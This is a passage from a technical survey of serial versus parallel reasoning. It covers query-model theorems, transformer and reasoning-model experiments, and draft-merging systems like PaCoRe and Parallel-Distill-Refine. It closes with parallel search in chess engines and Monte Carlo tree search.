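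One might object that these chains fail simply because they are too short to reach the target. The bridge-graph theorem deals with chains that are long enough to reach it but have little room for error. It uses graphs whose short paths have length l and whose long paths have length 2l, with no dead ends, so the shortest route from s to its target has length ld. It also restricts the algorithm to exploring outward from s, which rules out working back from the targets and meeting in the middle. For any δ between 0 and 1,

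- some algorithm makes (1 + δ)·2ld queries and succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−δ²d/2);
- every algorithm that makes at most (1 − δ)·(3/2)ld queries succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−3δ²d/4).

A majority vote among chains with the smaller budget therefore needs exp(Ω(d)) runs to be right two thirds of the time, so the number of runs grows at least exponentially with d. At each junction, the algorithm can't tell the short path from the long one until it has gone l steps. This gives it at most an even chance of crossing a stage in l queries, and otherwise it needs at least 2l. The average is at least 1.5l queries per stage, and over many stages a run that stays well below that average is as unlikely as a long series of coin flips with far more heads than tails.

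With 400 stages, l = 10 and δ = 0.2, the shortest route is 4,000 steps. A single chain with 9,600 queries succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. With 4,800 queries, which is still more than the shortest route needs, its chance of reaching the target is at most about 6 in a million. With a perfect checker, a system would need at least half a million of these shorter chains for a 95% chance that at least one reaches the target. If the chains that fail guess at random, a majority vote would need billions of chains to be right two thirds of the time, because the few informed votes have to outweigh the random variation among the rest.

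### Small transformers trained on short and long routes

To test the prediction, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers with four layers from scratch on bridge graphs of depth 1 to 5. The short paths had length 3, the long paths length 5 and the dead ends length 3. The models learned from one of three kinds of worked example:

- Shortest-Path examples list the nodes on the shortest route from s to its target.
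- Path examples list a direct route that may use some of the long paths.
- DFS examples list every node that a depth-first search visits, in order. Such a search follows one branch as far as it goes, then returns to the last junction with an unexplored branch.

All three kinds of model trained on the same number of tokens. The experimenters counted a chain as valid evidence if it started at s and ended at a target, and if every node after s had a neighbour earlier in the chain. At depth 5, the Shortest-Path model produced valid evidence 0.0% of the time, the Path model 11.16% of the time, and the DFS model every time.

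The Shortest-Path model had learned the format of the answer but couldn't see which branch was the short one, so it picked at random. Mirtaheri and colleagues calculate what random picking should achieve. Three branches leave the start, and one of them is the short path. At each later junction there are four unexplored branches: the short path, the long path, the dead end, and the path from the previous junction that the model did not take. The chance of choosing the short path every time is therefore

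1/3 × (1/4)^(d−1) = 1/(3·4^(d−1)),

which is 1/768 at depth 5. If the long path is also acceptable, the chance is 2/3 × (1/2)^(d−1), or 1/24 at depth 5. The number of independent guesses needed for a 95% chance of at least one success follows from the coverage formula:

| Depth | Chance of guessing the shortest route | Guesses for 95% | Chance of guessing any direct route | Guesses for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
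| 1 | 1/3 | 8 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/48 | 143 | 1/6 | 17 |
| 5 | 1/768 | about 2,300 | 1/24 | 71 |
| 10 | 1/786,432 | about 2.4 million | 1/768 | about 2,300 |

Each extra stage quadruples the number of shortest-route guesses but adds at most ten nodes to a depth-first trace, because a stage contains no more than ten nodes. In the experiments at depth 3, best-of-n accuracy closely followed the curves these probabilities predict. The number of samples the short-chain models needed to reach 95% accuracy rose exponentially with depth.

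The Path model scored 11.16%, somewhat better than the 4% or so expected from random picking. It sometimes backtracked after a wrong turn, although no training example showed backtracking. The experimenters then had Path models attempt 500,000 problems, trained on the chains that passed the check, and repeated the cycle. At depth 3, four cycles raised the share of valid evidence from 21.16% to 92.02%, and the chains became longer. The original models thus failed largely because their training examples required a choice that a small network could not make in one step. A network of the same size could solve the task using a longer but simpler procedure.

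Mirtaheri and colleagues also cut off the DFS model's chains at various lengths and sampled many of them, because judging parallel sampling only by models trained to give short answers would be unfair. Below a certain length, even exponentially more samples could not make up for a small reduction in chain length. Above that length, extra samples helped, but for the same total number of tokens, lengthening the chain still gave higher accuracy on depth-5 graphs than adding chains.

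### Open reasoning models

The experimenters ran the same experiment on three open models of 32 billion parameters (Qwen3, S1 and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), using a much smaller problem, a bridge graph with two stages and no dead ends. They made 32 randomly numbered versions of the graph and drew up to 64 chains for each. They kept every chain going to 4,096 tokens by replacing any attempt to stop with the word "wait". Then they cut the chains at evenly spaced points, asked for an answer at each, and computed the result of a majority vote.

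All three models did little better than chance without a chain of thought and could reach very high accuracy with a long one. Accuracy rose noticeably above chance only after roughly a thousand tokens, partly because the models used many of them to describe a general approach before following any edges. Voting among chains shorter than that improved accuracy almost not at all, but voting among longer chains did help. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, adding parallel samples uses compute more efficiently than lengthening the chains, because extra length brings diminishing returns.

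That conclusion fits poorly with the small DFS model, for which longer chains were the better use of tokens throughout. The results may differ because a general-purpose model can finish a two-stage problem well before 4,096 tokens. Forcing it to continue then adds little, while a vote can still correct occasional mistakes. Similarly, in the competition results in the previous section, independent samples helped mainly when each chain had room to finish.

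The language-model experiment shows a threshold, but it can't show exponential growth because it used only two stages and 32 versions of one graph. The evidence for that growth comes from the small transformers and from the theorems about the query model.

### Solving it in a few rounds of exchange

Mirtaheri and colleagues define parallel scaling as generating independent responses and then combining them. They count every other technique as sequential, including any in which workers share results along the way. This definition matters because connectivity is not inherently serial. Workers that exchange results can solve it in about log₂ n rounds by pointer jumping, also called path doubling.

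Eight nodes, numbered 1 to 8, form a line, and each has one worker. Each worker stores a pointer, which starts as the number of the next node. Node 8, the last, points to itself. In each round, every worker simultaneously replaces its own pointer with the pointer of the node it points to.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Node 7 | Node 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
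| Start | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In round 1, worker 1 points to node 2, finds that node 2 points to node 3, and changes its pointer to 3. In round 2, node 3 points to 5, so worker 1 changes its pointer to 5, and in round 3 it changes it to 8 in the same way. Pointers that have not reached the end double their reach each round, so three rounds replace seven steps along the line. The workers make 24 lookups in total, compared with 7 for a single walker. On a line of a million nodes, 20 rounds replace 999,999 steps, with about 20 times the total work.

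The edges of a two-path graph have no direction, so each worker needs two pointers, one in each direction. When a worker jumps, it takes whichever of the other node's pointers does not lead back to itself. For two lines of 1,024 nodes, 2,048 workers finish in ten rounds with about 41,000 pointer updates. But in the query model, the first 511 queries on the same graph give an isolated chain no information about the answer.

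Worker 1 can reach node 5 in round 2 only because it can use worker 3's result from round 1. If the workers can't see one another's results, each has to walk the line alone, and a vote at the end doesn't help because most of them have found nothing relevant. The exponential gap in *Let Me Think!* therefore applies to independent samples. It does not show that connectivity is hard to parallelize in general, as repeated squaring and some other problems in a later section appear to be.

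Logarithmically many rounds may also be the fewest possible for workers with limited memory. According to a well-known but unproven conjecture, machines that each hold a small part of the graph need at least about log n rounds to solve an almost identical problem, telling one large ring of nodes from two smaller ones.

Workers also have to exchange information in the right way to save steps. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) analyses questions that need k successive lookups, each using the previous result, with the facts divided equally among several agents. At each step of the method it describes, the agent that holds the next fact supplies it. This takes on the order of k steps, and in the worst case adding agents does not reduce that number. The method does keep communication as low as possible, at about k messages. Pointer jumping sends far more,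 because every worker looks something up in every round, even those whose nodes turn out to be irrelevant to the question.

### Transformers with logarithmic depth

A transformer can carry out a similar doubling procedure internally if it has enough layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies "looped" transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. It proves that one such network solves connectivity on any directed or undirected graph with n nodes after repeating a two-layer block log₂ n times, rounded up.

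The network keeps track of every pair of nodes at once, which lets it handle graphs that branch. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that some path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from node i to node j. The input gives B₀ directly. Each repetition then applies the rule

B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

One of the two layers checks all combinations of i, k and j, and the other collects the results for each pair. Including the layers at the start and end, the network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, which is 32 for a graph with 128 nodes.

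The construction saves depth but needs a lot of width. It uses n³ blank padding tokens as working space, one for each combination of three nodes, or about 2.1 million for 128 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal note that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes, but that would take about 10²⁸ padding tokens, and the number of layers would stop being the obstacle at far smaller sizes.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) had already shown that logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity. It contrasts transformers with a common kind of graph neural network, which needs depth that grows as a power of n because it passes messages only along the graph's edges. In a transformer, attention lets any position read any other, so the network can create shortcuts that the graph doesn't contain.

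Repeating layers is also more powerful than writing the same number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer whose chain grows only as log n remains within TC0, a tighter limit than the class L from their earlier work. A chain that short has only polynomially many possible values, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel. But a repeated layer updates the stored values at every position, and these have too many possible combinations to try. Widening the network doesn't substitute for depth either, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 at any polynomial width.

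They compared the effects of depth and width on a related task, tracking the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers, and separately 6-layer models of different widths, then measured the longest sequence on which the best model of each size was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 5 more layers, while doubling the width added only about 7 shuffles. According to the fitted curves, a 24-layer model of width 512 can handle about 310 shuffles, and a 6-layer model of width 1,024 can handle about 30.

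Merrill and Sabharwal did not train a model on connectivity itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which connectivity was harder for transformers to learn on larger graphs.

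## Merging parallel drafts over a few short rounds

Language models can also exchange results in rounds, as the graph workers did, but they pass text instead of pointers. Between rounds, the system condenses the chains' findings into a short message, and the next chains start from the question and that message. Experiments with such systems give some idea of how much of a long serial run the extra chains can replace and what information is lost in the messages.

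### Parallel-Distill-Refine

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, call their version Parallel-Distill-Refine. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several drafts in parallel, each from the problem and the current summary, which is empty at the start.
2. It condenses the drafts into a new summary with a fixed maximum length. Only the written-out solutions go into this step, because a program first deletes the thinking that led to them.
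3. The next round starts from the problem and the new summary, and the system throws everything else away.

The last round produces a single draft, which is the answer. A typical schedule has 16 drafts, then 8, then 4, then 1. The "summary" can be a text that compares all the drafts, or full copies of a few drafts chosen at random or by the model's grading.

Madaan and colleagues report two token counts for every run. The total budget counts the tokens read and written in all calls to the model. The sequential budget counts only those along the path that leads to the final answer, leaving out parallel drafts that are not on it. This second count is a proxy for waiting time and measures serial depth only approximately. It can overstate depth because it includes text that the model reads, which hardware can process in parallel. It can also understate depth, because a summary of all the drafts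 can't begin until the slowest one has finished, and that draft may not be on the counted path.

The cleanest comparison uses Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2024, with up to 24,576 thinking tokens per call. Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6% with a total budget of 442,000 tokens and a sequential budget of 172,000. Serial refinement, in which the model repeatedly revises one answer, needed 17 rounds to reach 90.4%, and all 442,000 of its tokens were sequential. The scores are averages over 16 runs of 30 questions, so the gap is one answer in 480. With nearly equal accuracy and the same total token budget, the parallel drafts cut the sequential budget by a factor of 2.57.

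The comparison on OpenAI's o3-mini fixed the sequential budget at 49,000 tokens and let the total budget vary. Serial refinement scored 81.5% on AIME 2024, and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 86.7%. A single long chain scored 76.9%, but one call could produce at most 26,624 tokens in these experiments, so the single chain may have had less serial reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, serial refinement generally made better use of a given total budget because it discards no drafts.

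These comparisons don't include voting over fresh attempts, which Gu and colleagues had found to work better than revision for the same Gemini model. Serial refinement is a fairly weak baseline, so the factor of 2.57 might shrink against a stronger serial method.

### PaCoRe

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did compare their system, *PaCoRe* (Parallel Coordinated Reasoning), with voting. It uses a model with 8 billion parameters and condenses chains more simply, with a program that keeps only each chain's final conclusion. All the conclusions from one round go into the prompt of every chain in the next, and the last round again has a single chain. The largest setting runs 32 chains, then 4, then 1. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), software that distributes requests among models, offers the same schedule as a ready-made option.

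The model needed training to make use of the messages. On programming problems, the starting model tended to ignore the other chains' conclusions and solve the problem from scratch, so adding chains hardly helped. Hu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on single merging steps. The model received a problem with 16 to 24 stored answers and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. To stop it from copying the most common answer, they kept only mathematics problems on which fewer than 9 of 24 stored answers were right on average, and programming problems on which fewer than 15 were. A later stage kept only problems that the partly trained model solved sometimes but not always. During training, the model got better at producing a correct solution when every message it received was wrong, a case in which voting always fails.

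If the longest chains in a three-round run have 70,000, 60,000 and 45,000 tokens, the serial depth is their sum, 175,000. Extracting the conclusions adds nothing because the model doesn't write them anew. Hu and colleagues report totals and not the length of each chain, but dividing a total by the number of chains gives an average, and multiplying that by the number of rounds gives a rough depth. The true depth is probably somewhat higher, since each round waits for its longest chain. The scores below are for HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students:

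| Method | Chains in each round | Total tokens | Approximate serial depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Starting model with a vote | 16 | 773,000 | 48,000 | 85.9% |
| Starting model with a vote | 256 | 12,376,000 | 48,000 | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, low | 4, 1 | 243,000 | 97,000 | 88.1% |
| PaCoRe, medium | 16, 1 | 869,000 | 102,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, high | 32, 4, 1 | 1,796,000 | 146,000 | 94.5% |

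Voting stopped improving after 16 chains, and merging four chains beat voting over 256 with about a fiftieth of the tokens. Some of this lead comes from the extra training, because the voting chains came from the model before that training.

Hu and colleagues stress that the 8-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5, which reached 93.2% with an average of 16,000 tokens. But PaCoRe used about 110 times as many tokens in total, and its serial depth was roughly nine times that of GPT-5 and about three times that of a single chain from the starting model. This is poor evidence that parallel chains can replace serial reasoning, because PaCoRe used more of both. The rounds let it reason for longer than its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) would allow in one chain.

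The advantage also varied by subject. On LiveCodeBench, the largest setting raised the score from 70.6% to 78.2%, still below GPT-5's 83.5%. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 0.0% to 2.3% with 2.7 million tokens per problem.

Hu and colleagues also compared width with depth. For the same number of chains, running them in parallel and merging once scored higher on HMMT than running them in sequence, with each chain given only the previous one's conclusion. This agrees with the earlier finding that going over a finished answer adds little. A chain given sixteen conclusions can compare them and find where they disagree, which is impossible with only one.

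### Serial repair in competitive programming

Revision can work much better if each round adds a good critique. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs and find errors in them. They tested it on AetherCode, a set of 456 hard programming competition problems. In each thread, the model writes a program and then judges it eight times independently. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise, the model gets one of the negative verdicts, along with the reasoning behind it, and tries to repair the program.

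A single program with no checking was correct about 34% of the time and took about 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, one thread of repeated repair reached about 49%, and independent attempts ranked by the same kind of verdict reached about 45%. Serial repair stayed ahead of independent attempts at every token budget, but levelled off at about 55% near 500,000 tokens. Sixteen threads of up to 16 rounds each reached about 61% with 7.6 million tokens per problem. GPT-5 scored about 46%.

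The last six points thus required about 15 times as many tokens. The extra tokens added little serial depth because the threads ran at the same time and exchanged nothing until a final ranking chose among all their programs. Unlike PaCoRe, the system runs its rounds as serial stages within each thread, and no thread receives another's attempts. Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggest sharing solutions and critiques between threads as a possible extension.

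As with best-of-n, the checker limited the system's accuracy. In a test with eight attempts and no repair, accuracy rose from about 43% to 48% when the checker gave eight verdicts per program instead of one. With a perfect checker, it would have reached 54%.

### Models that choose when to branch

In the systems described so far, the developer fixes the number of chains and rounds in advance. In adaptive parallel reasoning, the model chooses these numbers as it writes. It can issue a "spawn" command, which starts several child threads, each with instructions written by the model. The model resumes once all the threads have returned their results, a step called a "join". In *ThreadWeaver* (2025), the threads cannot read one another's text before the join.

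*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 4, 6 and 8 can make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The parent thread gives each child a different part of the search. A child that succeeds returns only its solution, and one that fails returns no solution, so dead ends don't fill up the parent's context.

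Researchers trained small models from scratch, some to search in a single chain and others to branch. After reinforcement learning, with a context window of about 4,000 tokens per thread, the branching model solved 83.4% of puzzles and the serial model solved 60.0%. Before reinforcement learning, at about 20,000 total tokens, branching solved 80.1%, compared with 66.6% for a vote among seven serial searches. With about five seconds per puzzle, branching solved 75.2% and serial search solved 57.3%. The longest sequence of tokens that the branching model had to generate one after another rarely exceeded 2,500, while the serial searches approached 3,000 tokens and were less accurate.

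Branching did worse than serial search below about 4,000 total tokens because it spent some of them managing threads. At higher budgets, its coverage also exceeded that of eight independent serial searches, 80.1% to 68.4%. Independent searches can repeat one another's work, which the parent thread can avoid by giving each child something different to try.

Reinforcement learning raised the branching model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, mostly by teaching it to start more threads. When it had to use ten threads, it scored 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after. Countdown suits this approach unusually well because different opening moves lead to separate searches and a program can check any solution immediately.

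Getting models to branch usefully is harder on ordinary mathematics. Xie and Lian describe how a reward for the number of threads leads models to start many short, useless ones. ThreadWeaver instead gives correct answers a bonus that grows with 1 − (critical path / total tokens), which is zero for a purely serial chain. In another system, Parallel-R1, the model went back to serial reasoning once the experimenters removed the reward for branching.

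*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to branch. A model can split a problem into parts that all need to be done, or it can try several approaches without knowing which will work. The paper classifies the steps in reasoning traces on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. For every model examined, more than half of the steps that could run in parallel were attempts at alternative approaches. The share for DeepSeek-V4 was 65.5%.

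Their own 8-billion-parameter model learned both kinds of branching. With the longest path limited to 2,048 tokens, it scored 34.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for the same model before reinforcement learning, when it had only had supervised fine-tuning on branching examples. Both versions could branch, so neither is a serial baseline. A version with the same kind of reinforcement learning but only a quarter of the reward for splitting up problems scored 16.7%, which suggests that the gain came from more branching and not just from more practice at mathematics. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, the advantage over fine-tuning alone fell to 5.5 points.

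Parason generated more tokens on harder questions, but the total stayed at about 1.7 times the number on the longest path. On the hardest AIME 2024 questions, the model generated 50,300 tokens on average, of which 29,000 were on the longest path. Running the branches in parallel shortened the wait from 716 seconds to 487.

The join can become a bottleneck if one thread has to read every report and write instructions for every worker. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, let workers write to one another directly. They trained a small model to solve sudoku with one worker per cell. Once a worker has only one possible digit left, it sends that digit to the cells in its row, column and box. The number of sequential tokens grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 1.2, compared with 1.8 for both a single chain and a system with a central parent.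 At these rates, going from a 9 × 9 grid to a 25 × 25 one would multiply the sequential tokens by about 12 with direct messages and about 40 without them. The puzzles were all solvable by repeatedly filling in cells with only one possible digit, so each worker needed messages from relatively few others.

### What a condensed message loses

Keeping the full chains would avoid the loss, but it works badly without special training. When Hu and colleagues passed whole chains to the next round, accuracy fell as they added more, and the context window soon limited how many would fit. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, from 26.1% with a single chain to 14.2% with eight full chains pasted into a prompt. The ParaThinker system also keeps the full chains, but it reuses the network's stored internal state for them and marks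 which chain each token came from. After training on this format, it scored 48.1%, compared with 41.0% for a vote over eight chains.

Madaan and colleagues looked at what happens when correct work is present but rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed four of the AIME 2024 questions, so they gave it more drafts and an extra round, and ran each question 16 times:

| Question | Correct first-round drafts | Correct final answers, smaller schedule | Correct final answers, larger schedule |
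|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

On the first question, correct drafts were rare, but the final answer after the merging rounds was usually correct. A vote among the drafts would probably have picked a wrong answer. The third question had as many correct drafts as the first, but its final answer was usually wrong. Either the summary left out the correct solution, or the model had it and failed to recognise it. There were too few runs for small differences between the schedules to mean much.

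In another test, they carried forward only wrong drafts. Accuracy dropped sharply, more for o3-mini than for Gemini. The choice of summary also affected accuracy. At the largest budget on AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a written summary of all the drafts and 72.1% with two drafts chosen at random. For Gemini, the figures were 87.7% and 79.6%.

A message can also carry unfinished work. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) pass on the last 4,000 tokens of each chain instead of its conclusion. Their model, which uses under a billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token, reached 91.9% on AIME 2025 and 89.6% on HMMT 2025 this way. The end of a chain shows how the model was working out its chosen approach, but Washbourne and colleagues note that planning and exploring alternatives tend to come near the beginning. A later round may therefore retry something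 an earlier chain had ruled out.

Splitting up a chain can hurt performance even when nothing runs in parallel. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one continuous chain with a relay of workers that pass written results along, on questions that require several linked facts. The single chain did better with the same number of thinking tokens. Instructions and message histories also use up tokens. *PACE* (2026) estimates how many tokens are left for each call by subtracting this overhead from the total budget and dividing by the number of agents times the number of rounds. If eight agents share 100,000 tokens over three rounds and each uses 2,000 in total on overhead, each call has 3,500 tokens for reasoning.

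But short messages don't rule out long calculations. Madaan and colleagues point to the classic result that a randomised algorithm can test whether two nodes of an undirected graph are connected by following random edges and remembering little more than its current position. A relay of short chains could do the same by passing along a note of a few tokens. This would save memory but not serial steps, because a random walk may need far more steps than the graph has nodes.

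### Rounds under a cap

A per-chain cap of 70,000 tokens would allow the three-round run, even though its depth is 175,000 tokens, because the dependent steps continue from one chain to the next through the messages. It would allow a relay for the same reason. An end-to-end cap of 70,000 tokens includes those steps, so it would stop the run after the first round and leave 32 independent answers to choose from.

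A developer could still fit several rounds under an end-to-end cap by making the chains shorter. The o3-mini results suggest this can help, since adding parallel drafts to serial refinement raised the score by about five points at the same sequential budget. But shortening the chains too far can lower scores. With about 16,000 reasoning tokens in total, ParaThinker scored 30.2% using four chains of 4,000 tokens and 22.3% using eight chains of 2,000. The original model, without ParaThinker's training, scored 26.1% using one chain of 16,000.

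Four merged chains did slightly better than one chain four times as long, not counting the final answer. This reduction in serial length is larger than the factor of 2.57 for Parallel-Distill-Refine, but the serial model was small and gained almost nothing from longer chains, scoring 27.4% even with 128,000 tokens. On these mathematics problems, merging has cut serial depth by a factor of roughly two to four, even in systems that ran many more chains.

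The difference matters when generation speed is capped. At 50 tokens per second, 442,000 sequential tokens take about two and a half hours, while 172,000 take just under an hour.

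## Tree search in board games and with language models

Tree search passes results between branches far more often than the merging systems do, because every score can change what the program examines next. Chess is a good place to study how well parallel search can replace serial search, because programmers have tried to run chess searches in parallel for decades and can measure the benefit by playing two versions of a program against each other thousands of times.

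### What pruning saves

A game tree starts from the current position and has a branch for every legal move, then one for every reply, and so on. The simplest program follows every branch to a fixed depth and estimates how good each final position is. Then it works backwards, assuming each player picks the move best for them.

This procedure needs very little serial depth. With a processor for every position, the program can score all the final positions at once and then choose the best moves level by level. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, and finding the best of 35 scores by comparing them in pairs takes 6 rounds. At a search depth of 8, where each player moves four times, that makes 48 rounds in a row. But the program would need a processor for each of the 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.25 trillion processors.

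Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then considers move B, and the first reply it checks wins the program's queen for nothing. B is already worse than A, so the program can skip the other 34 replies and everything that follows them. The program keeps two scores for these comparisons: alpha, which the player is already sure of getting, and beta, which the opponent can already hold the player to.

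The saving is greatest when the program always tries the best move first. It then has to establish two things. One good move for the player at each turn, tested against every reply, shows that the player can get at least a certain score, which takes 35⁴ final positions. One good reply for the opponent, tested against every move, shows that the player can't get more, which takes another 35⁴. The two sets share one position, so the total is

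35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249.

That is about 750,000 times fewer than 2.25 trillion. But what the program can skip depends on what it has already found. A processor that starts on move B while another is still working on move A has no score to compare B with, so it may have to examine all 35 replies.

### Searching the first branch before its siblings

A program can search moves in parallel and still keep most of the saving from alpha-beta pruning if it first waits for the result of one move. Leiserson (2018) explains this method, called "young siblings wait", in the MIT lecture *Speculative Parallelism & Leiserchess*. In a perfectly ordered tree, alpha-beta examines either one of the moves from a position or all of them. The program therefore searches the first move alone. If the result lets it skip the rest, it has wasted no work. Otherwise it will probably need all the others, so it searches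 them in parallel.

With perfect ordering and enough processors, this method needs only 2^(d/2+1) − 1 evaluations in a row for an even depth d. At depth 8 the comparison is as follows:

| Method | Final positions evaluated | Evaluations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 2.25 trillion | 1 |
| Alpha-beta on one processor, perfect order | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Young siblings wait, perfect order, unlimited processors | 3.0 million | 31 |

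Going from 3 million steps to 31 therefore takes no extra work if the program tries the right move first, but removing the last 30 steps multiplies the work by 750,000.

The program never knows for certain whether a move will let it skip the rest, though it can guess well. Engines search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. Researchers have reported programs whose trees come within 50% of the minimum size. When the guess is wrong and the second move allows the skip, other processors have already started on the remaining 33. The program can abort those searches, but the work already done is lost, and Leiserson concludes that parallel alpha-beta always wastes some work in practice. A refinement called Jamboree search limits the waste. It first tests sibling moves in parallel to find only whether each one beats the best so far, which takes less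 computation than an exact score. It then works out exact scores, one at a time, for the moves that pass.

Processors that share nothing do much worse. One early method gave each processor the whole tree but a different range of scores to search, because alpha-beta runs faster with a narrow range. Each still had to search at least a minimal tree, which limited the speedup to about fivefold however many processors were used.

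Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips spread over 30 computers. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in a 2002 paper that 24 chips on one computer searched quiet positions about 18 times as fast as a single chip, an efficiency of 75%. In positions with many long forcing sequences, they were only about 7 times as fast. The designers had only indirect evidence for the full machine. It suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions, where the 480 chips would have done the useful work of about 58, and 8% in positions with many forcing sequences, where they would have done the work of about 38.

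### More threads against more time

Modern engines coordinate their threads less and waste less computing time. In January 2016 the open-source engine Stockfish replaced young siblings wait with "lazy SMP", in which every thread searches the whole tree from the top. The threads store their results in a large shared table, so a thread that reaches a position already searched can look up the result. Small differences between the threads, such as starting some one level deeper, keep them from all doing the same work at once. The threads still duplicate some work, but they never wait for each other.

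Testers measure the benefit in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% and a 200-point lead means 76%. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, includes older matches with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. Eight threads gained 179 points over one thread, and one thread with eight times as much time gained 218. If every doubling of time adds the same number of points, using eight threads was equivalent to giving one thread about 5.5 times as much search time.

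Another of these matches comes close to testing a speed cap. Eight threads with 10 seconds for the game played one thread with 80 seconds, so both sides had the same total processor time. The eight threads scored 41%, a deficit of 66 points. Eight slow threads were thus weaker than one thread eight times as fast, but they beat a single slow thread by 327 points.

The loss is smaller with fewer threads. In *Stockfish 8*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, fastgm reported two matches of 3,000 games each. Two threads with half the time scored 49.0% against one thread, and four threads with a quarter of the time scored 47.4%. Another forum member, Kai Laskos, compared these deficits with the known value of extra time and calculated effective speedups of 1.91 and 3.52.

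Both figures fit Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 4.5%, which would limit the speedup to about 22 with any number of threads. In later Stockfish tests, 64 threads needed to search only about twice as many positions in total to match the strength of one thread, which amounts to a speedup of about 32, above that limit. These tests used a newer version of the engine, and they leave out hardware delays because they count positions instead of seconds. But they show that efficiency rises as the search gets longer, which the law's fixed serial fraction can't capture. The testers extrapolate, with what they call "a leap of faith", to an efficiency of 80% or more for over 300 threads in long tournament games.

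Grant (2024), in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, reports a similar pattern for Torch, a strong commercial engine that he helped to develop. Doubling the cores is "ALMOST as good" as doubling the time. Extra time has diminishing returns, as doubling it from one second per move to two gained Torch 87 points, and from two to four gained 78. In the same discussion, Uski (2024) gave Stockfish 17 either one core and three minutes or three cores and one minute. The single core scored 55.75%, but over only 200 games, which leaves a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.

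Uski also noticed that the single core searched about four levels deeper on average. In fastgm's four-thread match, the average depths were 28.6 for one thread and 26.3 for four. The parallel search was nearly as strong despite its shallower depth, presumably because the extra threads examined lines that the single thread had skipped. An engine's reported depth is therefore a poor measure of how well its threads work together.

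Parallel chess threads therefore do between 1.05 and 2 times as much total work as the serial search they replace, far less extra work than any of the language-model systems in the previous section require. They limit the extra work by reading and writing the shared table throughout the search.

### Monte Carlo tree search and virtual loss

Alpha-beta needs a quick and fairly reliable estimate of how good a position is. Go programs lacked one for decades, and a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. Monte Carlo tree search copes with this by growing the tree unevenly. In its classic form, it chooses at each position the move with the highest value of

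average result + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move, and c a constant that sets how much the search explores. Early programs estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game, and more recent ones use a neural network.

Each visit changes the averages that guide the next one, which makes the method serial. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) surveys three standard ways to run it in parallel:

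- Leaf parallelization sends all the workers to the same new position and averages their estimates. This makes one estimate more accurate but doesn't extend the tree any faster.
- Root parallelization grows a separate tree for each worker and combines the results at the end. Each tree is no larger than a single worker's would be, so this resembles voting over independent chains.
- Tree parallelization lets all the workers grow one tree together.

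The shared tree offers the most, but the selection rule is deterministic, so most threads will take similar paths, as *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) points out. If eight threads read the tree before any has recorded a result, all eight get the same averages, choose the same moves and reach the same position.

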